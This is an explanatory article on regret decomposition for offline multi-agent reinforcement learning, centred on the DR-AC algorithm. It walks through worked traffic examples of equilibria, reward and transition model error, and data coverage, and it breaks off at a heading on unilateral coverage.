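# Regret decomposition for multi-agent Markov games with learned rewards

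## The game, the learned models and the gap to be bounded

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards how to act in a shared environment, and each agent's own rewards depend on what the others do. Regret decomposition is a way of analysing such systems when the designer has to estimate the true rewards and dynamics from recorded data. The agents train in the estimated game but will act in the real one, so the designer wants to know how much an agent could still gain in the real game by changing its policy. The decomposition writes that gain as the sum of three parts, which come from errors in the estimated rewards, errors in the estimated dynamics, and whatever the agents failed to learn inside the estimated game.

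In *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL*, Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an algorithm they call DR-AC. Their motive was partly practical, since the well-known successes in Go, StarCraft II and poker relied on agents that could keep playing new games, which is often unsafe or impossible outside a simulator.

### Markov games and contextual games

In this example, N cars share a stretch of road. At the start of an episode, every car observes a public context c, such as the weather and signal timing, which stays fixed throughout the episode. At each step, car i has a local state sᵢ (its position and speed) and picks an action aᵢ (accelerate, hold or brake). It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on the joint state s and joint action a of all the cars. The reward might measure the car's progress minus a penalty for coming close to another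 car. The cars then move to new states. The episode lasts H steps.

A Markov game is a multi-step game in which the joint action of all agents sets each agent's reward and the next state. Zhan and colleagues study general-sum Markov games, where the agents' interests may conflict, coincide or partly overlap. Agent i's true mean reward is denoted r⋆ᵢ, and the true transition probabilities are denoted P⋆.

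A contextual game is the one-step case of a Markov game, with no states. Each agent sees a public context, takes one action and receives one reward. For example, suppose two cars reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each either goes or waits. A car scores 1 if it goes while the other waits, 0.5 if it waits while the other goes, and 0 if both go or both wait. This game can illustrate most of what follows.

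### Policies, deviations and the gap

A policy assigns probabilities to actions. Under a product policy each agent randomizes independently, and in Zhan and colleagues' setting agent i's part, πᵢ, depends only on the public context and agent i's own state, so a car may slow down because of rain or because it is near the bridge, but not because it sees another car. In *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe agents under a general joint policy as sharing one random seed, which can correlate their actions, while under a product policy each agent has its own seed.

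The value Vᵢ(π) is the total reward agent i expects over an episode when everyone follows π, averaged over contexts:

Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₕ r⋆ᵢ,ₕ(c, sₕ, aₕ) ], with h running from 1 to H.

The related Q-function fixes the state and action at some step and counts the expected reward from there on.

A deviation is an alternative policy μᵢ for one agent while the others keep theirs, which the notation π₋ᵢ stands for. The gap is the most an agent can gain in the true game by a deviation:

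Gapᵢ(π) = max over μᵢ of [ Vᵢ(μᵢ × π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

A product policy is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's gap is zero. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint policy, possibly correlated across agents, from which no agent gains by committing to a deviation in advance. In an ε-approximate CCE, no agent gains more than ε from such a deviation.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a coordinator who draws a pair of actions and recommends one to each player. The players decide in advance whether to commit to the scheme as a whole. At the bridge, the coordinator could toss a coin to choose between (go, wait) and (wait, go), which gives each car an average of 0.75. A car that ignores the coordinator averages 0.5 by always going and 0.25 by always waiting, so the coin toss is a CCE. The gap is −0.25 because a lone deviator loses the benefit of coordination. The gap cannot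 be negative under a product policy, where "no change" is always among the deviations.

The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because simple learning rules can reach it. Under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in reasonable time in every two-player game, as the review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains.

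### Training inside a learned game

In the offline setting, the designer has a fixed dataset with M independent samples for each step h. Each sample records the context, every agent's local state, action and next local state, and every agent's reward. The behavior policy, ν, is the policy that chose the recorded actions. Zhan and colleagues assume that, given the context, the recorded states and actions are independent across agents. This could hold for logs from cars that each ran a local policy of the kind above, provided the cars do not physically disturb one another, but it would fail for logs of human traffic because drivers react to each other.

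The designer uses the data to fit a learned reward r̂ᵢ for each agent and a learned transition model P̂. Together they define a learned game with the same agents and actions as the true one, and all training happens in this learned game.

The bridge game illustrates the danger. Suppose that in the data each car went 20% of the time and waited 80%, independently, so both went in only 4% of samples. Suppose also that the learned reward is exact except when both go, where it gives 0.8 instead of 0. Its mean squared error on the data is 0.04 × 0.8², or about 0.026, which looks like a decent fit. But in the learned game, going is the better choice whatever the other car does (0.8 against 0.5 if the other goes, 1 against 0 if it waits). Both cars therefore learn to go every time, and neither can gain by deviating in that game. In the true game both score 0, and either could gain 0.5 by waiting.

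The reward model was wrong on a small set of states and actions that rarely appeared in the data but that the trained policies reached constantly. This difference between the states and actions in the data and those reached by the policies being evaluated is called distribution shift.

### From regret to equilibrium

Training runs for T iterations and produces a sequence of product policies π¹, …, πᵀ. Regret measures how well an agent did over such a sequence. In Hartline's basic version, a learner picks one action per round, and its regret compares what it earned with what the best single action, chosen in hindsight, would have earned over the same rounds. A Markov game fits this mould too, because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, one can treat it as a one-step game whose "actions" are whole policies. That gives the definition in Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent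 Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, apart from the range of deviations they allow:

Regᵢ = max over μᵢ of Σₜ [ Vᵢ(μᵢ × πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ].

Let π̂ be the uniform mixture of the T policies. Before each episode, a single t is drawn uniformly at random from 1 to T, and every agent follows πᵗ throughout the episode. A three-line derivation relates the gap of π̂ to regret.

Vᵢ(π̂) = (1/T) Σₜ Vᵢ(πᵗ)

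Vᵢ(μᵢ × π̂₋ᵢ) = (1/T) Σₜ Vᵢ(μᵢ × πᵗ₋ᵢ), for every deviation μᵢ

Gapᵢ(π̂) = max over μᵢ of (1/T) Σₜ [ Vᵢ(μᵢ × πᵗ₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵗ) ] = Regᵢ / T

The first two lines hold because the expected reward under a random draw is the average of the expected rewards. The third line subtracts one from the other and takes the best deviation. So if every agent's regret is at most εT, the mixture is an ε-approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues note that the converse also holds.

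The maximum is outside the sum, so the same deviation must apply in all T iterations. Suppose training at the bridge passes once through each of the four action pairs. If car 1 could decide separately in each iteration whether to switch, it would gain 0.5 when both cars go, 1 when both wait and nothing in the other two cases, an average of 0.375. The best single action, always going, would have earned 0.5 per iteration. Car 1 actually earned 0.375, so the mixture's gap is only 0.125.

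How fast the error falls depends on the learning rule. Hartline gives a bound of 2√(ln d / T) on average regret for exponential weights, a standard rule, with d actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) proves a bound on total regret that does not grow with T, 96√N (2 + log d), for finite games in which all agents use the paper's rule and see exact expected payoffs. Because its constant is larger, the newer bound requires fewer iterations only when the target error is small. With ten agents and five actions each, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about 64,000 iterations by the older bound and about 110,000 by the newer one. For an error of 0.001, the older bound requires about 6.4 million and the newer one about 1.1 million.

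A better learning rule can reduce only the online-learning term, which is the agents' regret inside the learned game. For the two cars that always go, this term was already zero while the true gap was 0.5. The rest of the gap comes from model error, which Zhan and colleagues isolate with an exact split into five terms.

### The mixture needs a shared draw

All agents have to use the same t. Suppose T = 2, with π¹ = (go, wait) and π² = (wait, go). A shared draw reproduces the coordinator's coin toss, and each car earns 0.75. If each car drew its own t, each would go half the time, independently of the other. Both would be on the bridge in a quarter of episodes, and each car would average 0.375. Either car could then gain 0.125 by always going.

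So the mixture is a CCE but not generally a Nash equilibrium. Soleymani and Piliouras note that averaging product distributions need not yield a product distribution, and that small regret does not in general make the agents' separately averaged strategies an approximate Nash equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, are the classical exception, and *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states the theorem for both cases. In practice, the cars need only a shared draw, which a random number broadcast with the public context would provide.

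### Decoupled transitions

The mixture draws t once for the whole episode, so when an episode has more than one step, an agent may be able to infer from what it observes which πᵗ the others are following and adjust. Foster and colleagues stress that the best response to a mixture therefore depends in general on the history of play, even when every policy in the mixture depends only on the current state.

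Low regret against such history-dependent deviations is not achievable in general. Foster and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm given the description of a three-player Markov game can always output a sequence of product policies with sublinear regret for every agent. When the game is unknown, the number of episodes an algorithm must observe grows exponentially with the number of agents. Earlier work achieved sublinear regret against the narrower class of deviations that use only the current state, but Zhan and colleagues point out that this work covers only games small enough to tabulate.

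They avoid the problem by assuming decoupled transitions, meaning that each agent's next local state depends only on its own state and action, given the public context. Agent i's next state therefore follows P⋆ᵢ(s′ᵢ | c, sᵢ, aᵢ). The assumption is reasonable for a car, whose next position depends on its present position, its speed and its pedals, but it fails when cars collide or one physically blocks another. The rewards may still depend on all the agents. Zhan and colleagues list sensor coverage, autonomous vehicles and robotics as areas where the assumption is useful.

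Under this assumption, agent i cannot influence which states the other agents visit, so averaging over those agents leaves a single-agent problem with fixed dynamics. Agent i's past states also carry no information about t, so a deviation that remembers them does no better than the best deviation that depends only on the current state. The definition of the gap allows only this second kind. It excludes deviations that also track the agent's rewards during the episode, although those rewards might reveal something about t.

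### Measuring distance from the data

Two measures of distribution shift recur in the bounds. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative difference between two distributions. For a policy p and the behavior policy ν it is

χ²(p, ν) = Σₐ ν(a) · (p(a)/ν(a) − 1)².

In the earlier data, a car waited 80% of the time and went 20%. For a policy that waits half the time and goes half the time, the ratios p/ν are 0.625 for waiting and 2.5 for going, so the divergence is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 1.5² = 0.5625. For a policy that always goes, the divergence is 4.

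The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio of a state or action's probability under a policy to its probability in the data. It is 2.5 for the half-and-half policy and 5 for the policy that always goes. The maximum over all policies is also 5, because some policy always picks the action that is rarest in the data. If an action never appears in the data, this maximum is infinite.

The largest ratio and the divergence can differ greatly for rare events. If cars in the data went 0.1% of the time and a policy goes 2% of the time, the largest ratio is 20 but the divergence is only about 0.36. The divergence is an average, so a large ratio on an action that the policy seldom takes adds little to it.

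Zhan and colleagues use the divergence for actions because the training procedure can penalize it directly. For states they need a bound on the ratio, because policies whose action probabilities stay close to those in the data can still reach quite different states, and the algorithm cannot directly control which states they reach.

### DR-AC in outline

DR-AC stands for Decentralized Regularized Actor-Critic. In actor-critic methods, a critic estimates how good each action is under the current policies, and an actor shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

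1. Fit each agent's reward r̂ᵢ by least squares and its transition model P̂ᵢ by maximum likelihood, both on the fixed dataset. Set every agent's starting policy to its behavior policy νᵢ.
2. Critic update: for each agent, step, local state and action, compute the expected future reward in the learned game, averaging over where the other agents are and what they do under their current policies.
3. Actor update: move each agent's policy towards actions with higher estimates, with one penalty (of weight λ) for straying from the behavior policy and another (governed by the step size η) for moving far in a single iteration.
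4. Repeat the critic and actor updates T times, and return the uniform mixture of the product policies.

The method saves computation in the actor update because each agent's update involves only its own actions. With ten cars and five actions each, every car solves a quadratic problem in five variables at each context and local state, whereas a method that used joint actions would have to handle 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, of them.

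Training is decentralized in the sense that each agent updates its policy separately, but the critic depends on the current policies of all the other agents. To estimate it, Zhan and colleagues use a simulator that runs everyone's current policy in the learned game up to step h, resets agent i to a state drawn from the dataset, plays on to the end and fits a regression to the resulting totals. All N policies therefore have to be held in one place during training.

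## Splitting the gap into reward, transition and learning terms

The gap is the true value of a deviation minus the true value of the trained policies. The designer cannot compute either value, but can compute their counterparts in the learned game. Adding and subtracting these counterparts leaves the gap unchanged but splits it into differences in which only one thing changes.

### Three terms for contextual games

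Let μᵗ stand for the joint policy in which agent i follows the deviation μᵢ while the others keep to their policies from iteration t, πᵗ₋ᵢ. Write r⋆ᵢ(π) for agent i's average true reward when everyone follows π, and r̂ᵢ(π) for its average learned reward. Then

r⋆ᵢ(μᵗ) − r⋆ᵢ(πᵗ) = [ r⋆ᵢ(μᵗ) − r̂ᵢ(μᵗ) ] + [ r̂ᵢ(πᵗ) − r⋆ᵢ(πᵗ) ] + [ r̂ᵢ(μᵗ) − r̂ᵢ(πᵗ) ].

Each learned value is added once and subtracted once on the right side, so the learned values cancel, leaving the left side. Zhan and colleagues start their analysis of contextual games from this identity, summed over the T iterations.

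The first bracket is the reward error under the deviation, true minus learned, so it is positive when the learned reward undervalues the deviation. The middle bracket is the reward error under the trained policies with the opposite sign, learned minus true, so it is positive when the learned reward overvalues those policies. The last bracket is the gain from deviating inside the learned game. Its average over the T iterations is agent i's average regret against μᵢ in that game.

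Each term can be calculated in a small example where agent 2 always plays action 1. Agent 1's true reward is 0.2 for action 0 and 0.8 for action 1, but the learned reward is 0.3 for both. In this example, training leaves agent 1 playing action 0, and the deviation is to play action 1 instead.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error under the deviation | 0.8 − 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reward error under the trained policies | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |
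| Gain in the learned game | 0.3 − 0.3 | 0 |
| True gain | 0.8 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Agent 1 has no regret in the learned game, where the two actions look equally good, but has a gap of 0.6 in the true game.

The identity holds for each deviation separately, but maximizing each term separately gives only an upper bound on the gap. At the narrow bridge, both cars learned to go, so one possible deviation is to wait. The learned reward for waiting is exact, so the reward error under this deviation is 0. The reward error under the trained policies is 0.8, and the gain in the learned game is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. These three terms add up to the true gap of 0.5. However, a car's regret in the learned game is 0, because its best deviation there is to keep going. Adding the largest value of each term therefore gives 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, which is larger than the true gap.

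### Why the reward error appears twice

A gain is a difference between two values, and errors in the learned reward may affect both. If the learned reward in the 0.6 example were 0.2 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, the reward error under the trained policy would be 0. A designer who ran that policy and compared the reward it earned with the learned reward would find nothing wrong. The gap would still be 0.6, with 0.7 from the deviation's reward error and −0.1 from the learned game. In the bridge example, the whole reward error comes from the trained policies instead. The data therefore have to be informative about both the trained policies and the deviations.

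The opposite signs also allow errors to cancel. If the learned rewards are 0.1 and 0.7, both too low by 0.1, the terms are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6. The entire gain then appears as regret in the learned game, and ordinary training would remove it by moving agent 1 to action 1. Any error that depends only on the context and the other agents' actions cancels in the same way, because the other agents behave identically whether or not agent i deviates, so the error has the same average in both cases. The harmful errors are those in comparing the agent's own actions.

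Proofs often lose this advantage. Zhan and colleagues bound the size of each of the two reward errors separately, which doesn't account for cancellation when the errors have opposite signs. Their guarantee can therefore be pessimistic when a reward model's errors are mostly the same across all of an agent's actions.

### Five terms for Markov games

In a game with several steps, the learned dynamics can be wrong too. Write Vᵢ(π; r, P) for agent i's value when everyone follows π, the rewards are r and the dynamics are P. The true value is Vᵢ(π; r⋆, P⋆), and the value in the learned game is Vᵢ(π; r̂, P̂). The derivation moves from the deviation's true value to the trained policies' true value by way of the learned game, changing one ingredient at each arrow:

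Vᵢ(μᵗ; r⋆, P⋆) → Vᵢ(μᵗ; r̂, P⋆) → Vᵢ(μᵗ; r̂, P̂) → Vᵢ(πᵗ; r̂, P̂) → Vᵢ(πᵗ; r̂, P⋆) → Vᵢ(πᵗ; r⋆, P⋆)

Subtracting each value from the one before it gives five differences. They add up to the first value minus the last, which is the true gain from deviating in iteration t.

| Term | Difference | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error under the deviation | Vᵢ(μᵗ; r⋆, P⋆) − Vᵢ(μᵗ; r̂, P⋆) | μᵗ |
| Transition error under the deviation | Vᵢ(μᵗ; r̂, P⋆) − Vᵢ(μᵗ; r̂, P̂) | μᵗ |
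| Gain in the learned game | Vᵢ(μᵗ; r̂, P̂) − Vᵢ(πᵗ; r̂, P̂) | μᵗ against πᵗ |
| Transition error under the trained policies | Vᵢ(πᵗ; r̂, P̂) − Vᵢ(πᵗ; r̂, P⋆) | πᵗ |
| Reward error under the trained policies | Vᵢ(πᵗ; r̂, P⋆) − Vᵢ(πᵗ; r⋆, P⋆) | πᵗ |

All five terms have a plus sign. As in the one-step case, the model errors are true minus learned under the deviation and learned minus true under the trained policies. Averaging over t and taking the best deviation gives the gap of the mixture that DR-AC returns. With a single step and no states, the transition errors are zero, which leaves the three-term identity.

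Two of the values in the chain, those with learned rewards and true dynamics, belong to neither game. Nobody can compute them, but they separate the two kinds of model error. Because the dynamics are the same on both sides of each reward error, it reduces to a sum over steps. Under the deviation it is

Σₕ E[ r⋆ᵢ,ₕ(c, sₕ, aₕ) − r̂ᵢ,ₕ(c, sₕ, aₕ) ],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that μᵗ reaches under the true dynamics.

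The split is an identity, so it holds regardless of how accurate the models are. It requires only that the two games share their agents, contexts, states, actions and starting point, and that the values are finite. The five terms add up to the true gain even if r̂ and P̂ are random guesses, the dataset is tiny, and each agent's movements depend on everyone else's actions.

Bounding the terms requires assumptions, because only the gain in the learned game is computable and the other four depend on unknown quantities. Zhan and colleagues assume that their model classes contain the true rewards and dynamics, that the data cover the relevant states, and that transitions are decoupled. They also assume that each agent's reward is a sum of parts that each involve only a few agents, which keeps the reward errors from growing exponentially with the number of agents. Even with these assumptions, they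 bound the terms only for deviations within a chosen chi-squared divergence of the behavior policy, and they add separately whatever the agent could gain from a deviation further away.

### Replacing the dynamics before the reward

The chain could equally well replace the dynamics first. A two-step example shows the effect. A car chooses between a side road and a main road, then meets either a clear road, with a true reward of 1, or roadworks, with a reward of 0. Under the true dynamics, the side road leads to a clear road 90% of the time and the main road 50%. Under the learned dynamics, these probabilities are 40% and 60%, and the learned reward for a clear road is 0.8. The main road is therefore worth 0.48 in the learned game and the side road 0.32, so training selects the main road. The true gain from deviating to the side road is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

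| Term | Reward replaced first | Dynamics replaced first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error, side road | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Transition error, side road | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Gain in the learned game | 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16 | 0.32 − 0.48 = −0.16 |
| Transition error, main road | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Reward error, main road | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10 | 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.12 |
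| Total | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The order in which the learned reward and dynamics replace the true ones affects the reward and transition terms, but not the total or the gain in the learned game. If the reward is replaced first, the reward error is measured at the states the policies reach under the true dynamics, and the transition errors use the learned reward. If the dynamics are replaced first, the reward error is measured at the states the policies reach in the learned model, and the transition errors use the true reward.

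For offline data, replacing the reward first is more convenient. The recorded states come from the real environment, and Zhan and colleagues' coverage condition compares them with the states that policies reach there. A flawed transition model could send a car to places that no policy reaches in the real environment and that are missing from the data. The coverage condition would not limit the learned reward in those places. An analyst who replaces the transitions first can avoid this problem by moving the average back to the real states, but that adds another transition error.

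*On Training in Imagination* (2026) uses the dynamics-first order for a single agent in a deterministic environment. At each step it compares the true reward at the real state with the true reward at the imagined state, and then the true and learned rewards at the imagined state. This order works because the paper limits the reward error at whatever state the model visits, including imagined ones. The order also requires the true reward to vary smoothly, since otherwise a small drift between the real and imagined states could change it a lot. Replacing the reward first would instead require smoothness of the learned reward, which the designer can inspect.

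### The simulation lemma

The reward and transition errors each compare one policy in two environments. The standard tool for this is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), has a single agent explore an unknown environment. It builds a model of the states it has visited often and plans in that model, so Kearns and Singh needed to show that a policy's return in the model is close to its return in the real environment.

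Kearns and Singh proved that a model gets every policy's discounted return right to within ε if each of its mean rewards and transition probabilities is within α of the truth, where α is at most of the order (ε / (S·H·G))². Here S is the number of states, H is a horizon long enough that later rewards hardly matter, and G is the largest possible return over H steps. The requirement is severe. With 100 states, 10 steps, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound on α is about 10⁻¹⁰, ignoring the constant.

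The proof works with whole paths through the environment. Paths that use a very improbable transition contribute little to the return, so a crude bound is enough for them. On the remaining paths, an error of α in each transition probability is small relative to that probability, and the relative errors compound over H steps. This bounds the size of the difference but doesn't give its sign.

Later versions separate the two sources of error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the usual modern form as

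|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²),

where ε_R and ε_T are the largest one-step errors in the reward and in the next-state distribution, and γ is the discount factor, by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. The paper's criticism is that the transition part soon counts more probability as misplaced than exists. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no two values can differ by more than 100, yet a transition error of 0.05 already gives a bound of about 248. The authors obtain a tighter bound by tracking how far the two state distributions have drifted apart at each step.

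There is also an exact version, which suits the five-term split better. For the transition error under a policy π it is

Vᵢ(π; r̂, P⋆) − Vᵢ(π; r̂, P̂) = Σₕ E[ Σₛ′ ( P⋆ₕ(s′ | c, sₕ, aₕ) − P̂ₕ(s′ | c, sₕ, aₕ) ) · V̂ᵢ,ₕ₊₁(c, s′) ].

The expectation is over trajectories of π in the true environment, and V̂ᵢ,ₕ₊₁ is the learned game's value from the next step on. Each step contributes the difference between the model's and the true transition probabilities, weighted by the learned values of the next states. An error that shifts probability between two states of equal learned value therefore contributes nothing. For the side road, the weighted difference is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, as shown in the table.

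*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the discounted counterpart by unrolling the difference in values one step at a time along a real trajectory. The difference can also be unrolled along trajectories in the learned model, with the true value function inside the average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a bound of this kind. This form may be preferable when model trajectories can be generated without limit, but the real-trajectory form is easier to connect to a fixed dataset. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the difference in values step by step into both transition and reward errors, and applies the result to exploration.

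### The performance difference lemma

The gain in the learned game compares two policies in one environment, so it needs a different tool. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first references for this tool, and notes that versions for fixed-length episodes are now widespread in the literature.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to update a single agent's policy in a way that reliably improves it. Their lemma uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more the agent expects to earn by taking that action once and then returning to its old policy than by following the old policy throughout. It states that the new policy's value minus the old policy's value equals the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's trajectory. The proof again adds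 and subtracts terms, this time the old policy's value at every state on the new trajectory, and then regroups them so that each step becomes an advantage.

This lemma, an exact identity in its original form, evaluates the old policy's advantages at the states the new policy visits. Kakade and Langford warned that a policy can therefore look almost impossible to improve at the states it usually visits, even when large advantages remain at states it seldom reaches but a better policy would visit often. Their bound on the distance from the optimum contains the largest ratio between the optimal policy's state probabilities and those of the training distribution. This ratio is closely related to the concentrability coefficient.

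The lemma also holds for several agents if only one of them changes its policy, because the others can then be treated as part of the environment. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) proves such a version, with an extra penalty term, for a game in which every agent also faces an adversary. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* present the two tools as versions of the performance difference lemma. One version compares different policies in the same environment, another compares the same policy in different environments, and the most general version changes both.

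Zhan and colleagues apply the lemma inside the learned game. They show that the critic's estimate Q̂ᵗᵢ,ₕ, an average over the other agents, obeys the same step-by-step recursion as an ordinary single-agent Q-function, which makes the single-agent lemma available:

Vᵢ(μᵗ; r̂, P̂) − Vᵢ(πᵗ; r̂, P̂) = Σₕ E[ Σₐ ( μᵢ,ₕ(a | c, sᵢ,ₕ) − πᵗᵢ,ₕ(a | c, sᵢ,ₕ) ) · Q̂ᵗᵢ,ₕ(c, sᵢ,ₕ, a) ].

The expectation is over the local states that μᵢ reaches in the learned game. With decoupled transitions, these states depend only on agent i's policy, so they are the same in every training iteration even though the other agents' policies change. One can therefore sum over the T iterations separately at each state. Regret over whole policies becomes a weighted average of ordinary regrets over actions, one for each context, step and local state, which is why DR-AC can update each state's action probabilities separately.

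## Bounding reward error and checking what the data cover

Both reward errors in the five-term split compare the learned reward with the true reward at the states and actions some policy reaches. But the designer can fit the learned reward only to the recorded states and actions. Bounding these errors therefore requires a limit on the error on the data and a limit on how much that error can grow under a different policy.

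### The error on the data

For each agent and step, DR-AC's least-squares fit picks, from a set R of candidate reward functions, the one with the smallest total squared distance from the recorded rewards. Zhan and colleagues rely on a standard guarantee for this procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fits for all agents and steps satisfy

E[ (r⋆ᵢ,ₕ − r̂ᵢ,ₕ)² ] ≤ ε_data, where ε_data is of order log(NH|R|/δ) / M.

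The expectation is over contexts, states and actions that follow the same distribution as the dataset. |R| is the number of candidates, and δ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. N and H appear because there are N × H separate regressions and all of them have to succeed at once. With ten cars, 20 steps, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 22. If M = 10,000, the mean squared error is then about 0.0022, or a typical error of about 0.05 on a reward between 0 and 1. (This calculation and the later ones set the unspecified constant to 1.)

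The probability that noise makes a candidate with mean squared error v fit M samples better than the true reward does falls exponentially in M × v. Summing this probability over all |R| candidates and requiring the total to stay below δ gives the guaranteed error bound, which is of order log(|R|/δ) / M.

Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of candidates from a million to a trillion raises the 22 only to 36. But a neural network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, whose logarithm is about 222,000, so counting functions gives a useful bound only when M is well above that number. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace |R| with a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely.

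The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that R contains the true reward function. If it doesn't, the class is misspecified, and the bound becomes, up to constants, the error of the best candidate in R plus the original term. Only the original term shrinks with more data.

Suppose every candidate reward function for the narrow bridge ignores what the other car does. In the data each car goes 20% of the time, so the best candidate gives 0.8 for going and 0.1 for waiting. Its mean squared error is 0.064 even with unlimited data. Both cars then learn to go every time, and both score 0. A held-out sample may not reveal the problem, because the squared error measured on it also includes the noise in the rewards, and the designer usually doesn't know how large that noise is.

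### Carrying the error over to another policy

Zhan and colleagues move from the data to another policy with a lemma that holds for any function f and any two distributions p and ν:

E_p[f] ≤ √( E_ν[f²] · (1 + χ²(p, ν)) ).

It follows from writing E_p[f] as the sum of ν(z) · (p(z)/ν(z)) · f(z) over all outcomes z and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This gives the upper bound √(E_ν[f²]) · √(Σ p(z)²/ν(z)), where the sum equals 1 + χ²(p, ν). Setting f to the absolute difference between the true and learned rewards bounds both reward errors.

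In the original bridge example, where the only mistake was a learned reward of 0.8 when both cars go, the mean squared error on the data was 0.0256. If both cars always go, 1 + χ² is 25, so the lemma gives a bound of √(0.0256 × 25) = 0.8, which equals the true error. If each car independently goes half the time, the bound is 0.25 and the true error is 0.2. The bound is exact in the first case because the new policies reach only the outcome with the wrong reward. This shows that no general bound based on the same two quantities could be tighter.

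The factor 1 + χ² is also the average of the ratio p/ν under the new policy, so it never exceeds the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest value of that ratio.

### How the factor multiplies across agents

When all agents randomize independently, both in the data and under the new policies, the joint policy's factor is the product of the individual agents' factors (averaged over contexts, if there are several). The table shows the result when every car in the data goes 20% of the time.

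| Number of cars | All go half the time | All always go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 25 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 87 | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 7,500 | 95 million million |

Since ε_data is proportional to 1/M, the factor has the same effect as dividing the number of samples by that factor. With ten cars that each go half the time, 10,000 samples give the same guarantee as about 115 samples collected under the new policies. To reduce the reward error to 0.1 with the earlier logarithm of 22, the designer would need about 190,000 samples. If all ten cars always go, the designer would need about 22 billion.

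States add another factor to the error bound. Zhan and colleagues assume that no policy makes any local state more than C_S times as likely as it is in the data. For a reward that depends on all N agents, the squared error can then grow by a factor of up to C_S^N, which is 1,024 for ten cars with C_S = 2. The bound on an episode's reward error is the sum of the bounds for its H steps.

These products assume that the reward can depend on all the agents in an arbitrary way. If the interaction rank is low, the exponent drops from N to the smaller K. DR-AC's penalty also limits how far the trained policies stray from the behavior policy, but nothing in training limits which policy an agent deviates to, because the gap is a maximum over every policy the agent might switch to.

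### Why covering the equilibrium is enough for one agent but not for games

A single agent can learn a good policy from data that cover only the best policy. The method is called pessimism: subtract a penalty from each action's estimated reward, with larger penalties where the data are thinner, so that the result r_low is (with high probability) never above the true reward. Then choose the action â with the highest r_low. If a⋆ is the truly best action,

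r⋆(a⋆) − r⋆(â) ≤ r⋆(a⋆) − r_low(â) ≤ r⋆(a⋆) − r_low(a⋆).

The first inequality holds because r_low never exceeds the true reward, and the second because â maximizes r_low. The loss depends only on how well the data cover a⋆. Poor data on the other actions do no harm, since the agent can avoid those actions.

In a game, an agent can avoid an untested action, but verifying an equilibrium still requires knowing whether any player would gain by taking it. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) illustrates the problem with a pair of one-step games. The row player wants the number in the table to be high, and the column player wants it to be low.

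| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The data contain every pair except (a₂, b₁), in equal proportions, so they look identical in the two games. The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2. In both games, the data cover the equilibrium and all but one deviation from it.

Suppose the true game is game 2 but least squares happens to return the payoffs of game 1. The error on the data is zero, and training settles on (a₁, b₁). The row player would gain 0.75 in the true game by switching to a₂. In the three-term split, the reward error under the deviation is 1, the reward error under the trained policies is 0, and the gain in the learned game is −0.25.

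No algorithm can avoid this problem. For any pair of policies, the sum of both players' gaps across games 1 and 2 is at least 0.5, so the gaps in at least one game add up to 0.25 or more, however much data the designer collects. Cui and Du's own pessimistic algorithm does worse here. It scores the missing pair as 0 when planning for the row player and as 1 when planning for the column player. It therefore returns (a₁, b₂), for which the gaps add up to 0.5 in each game.

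Aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) instead of a Nash equilibrium doesn't help either. In a zero-sum game, the sum of the two gaps depends only on each player's own action probabilities, because any correlation between the players cancels out.

### Unilateral coverage

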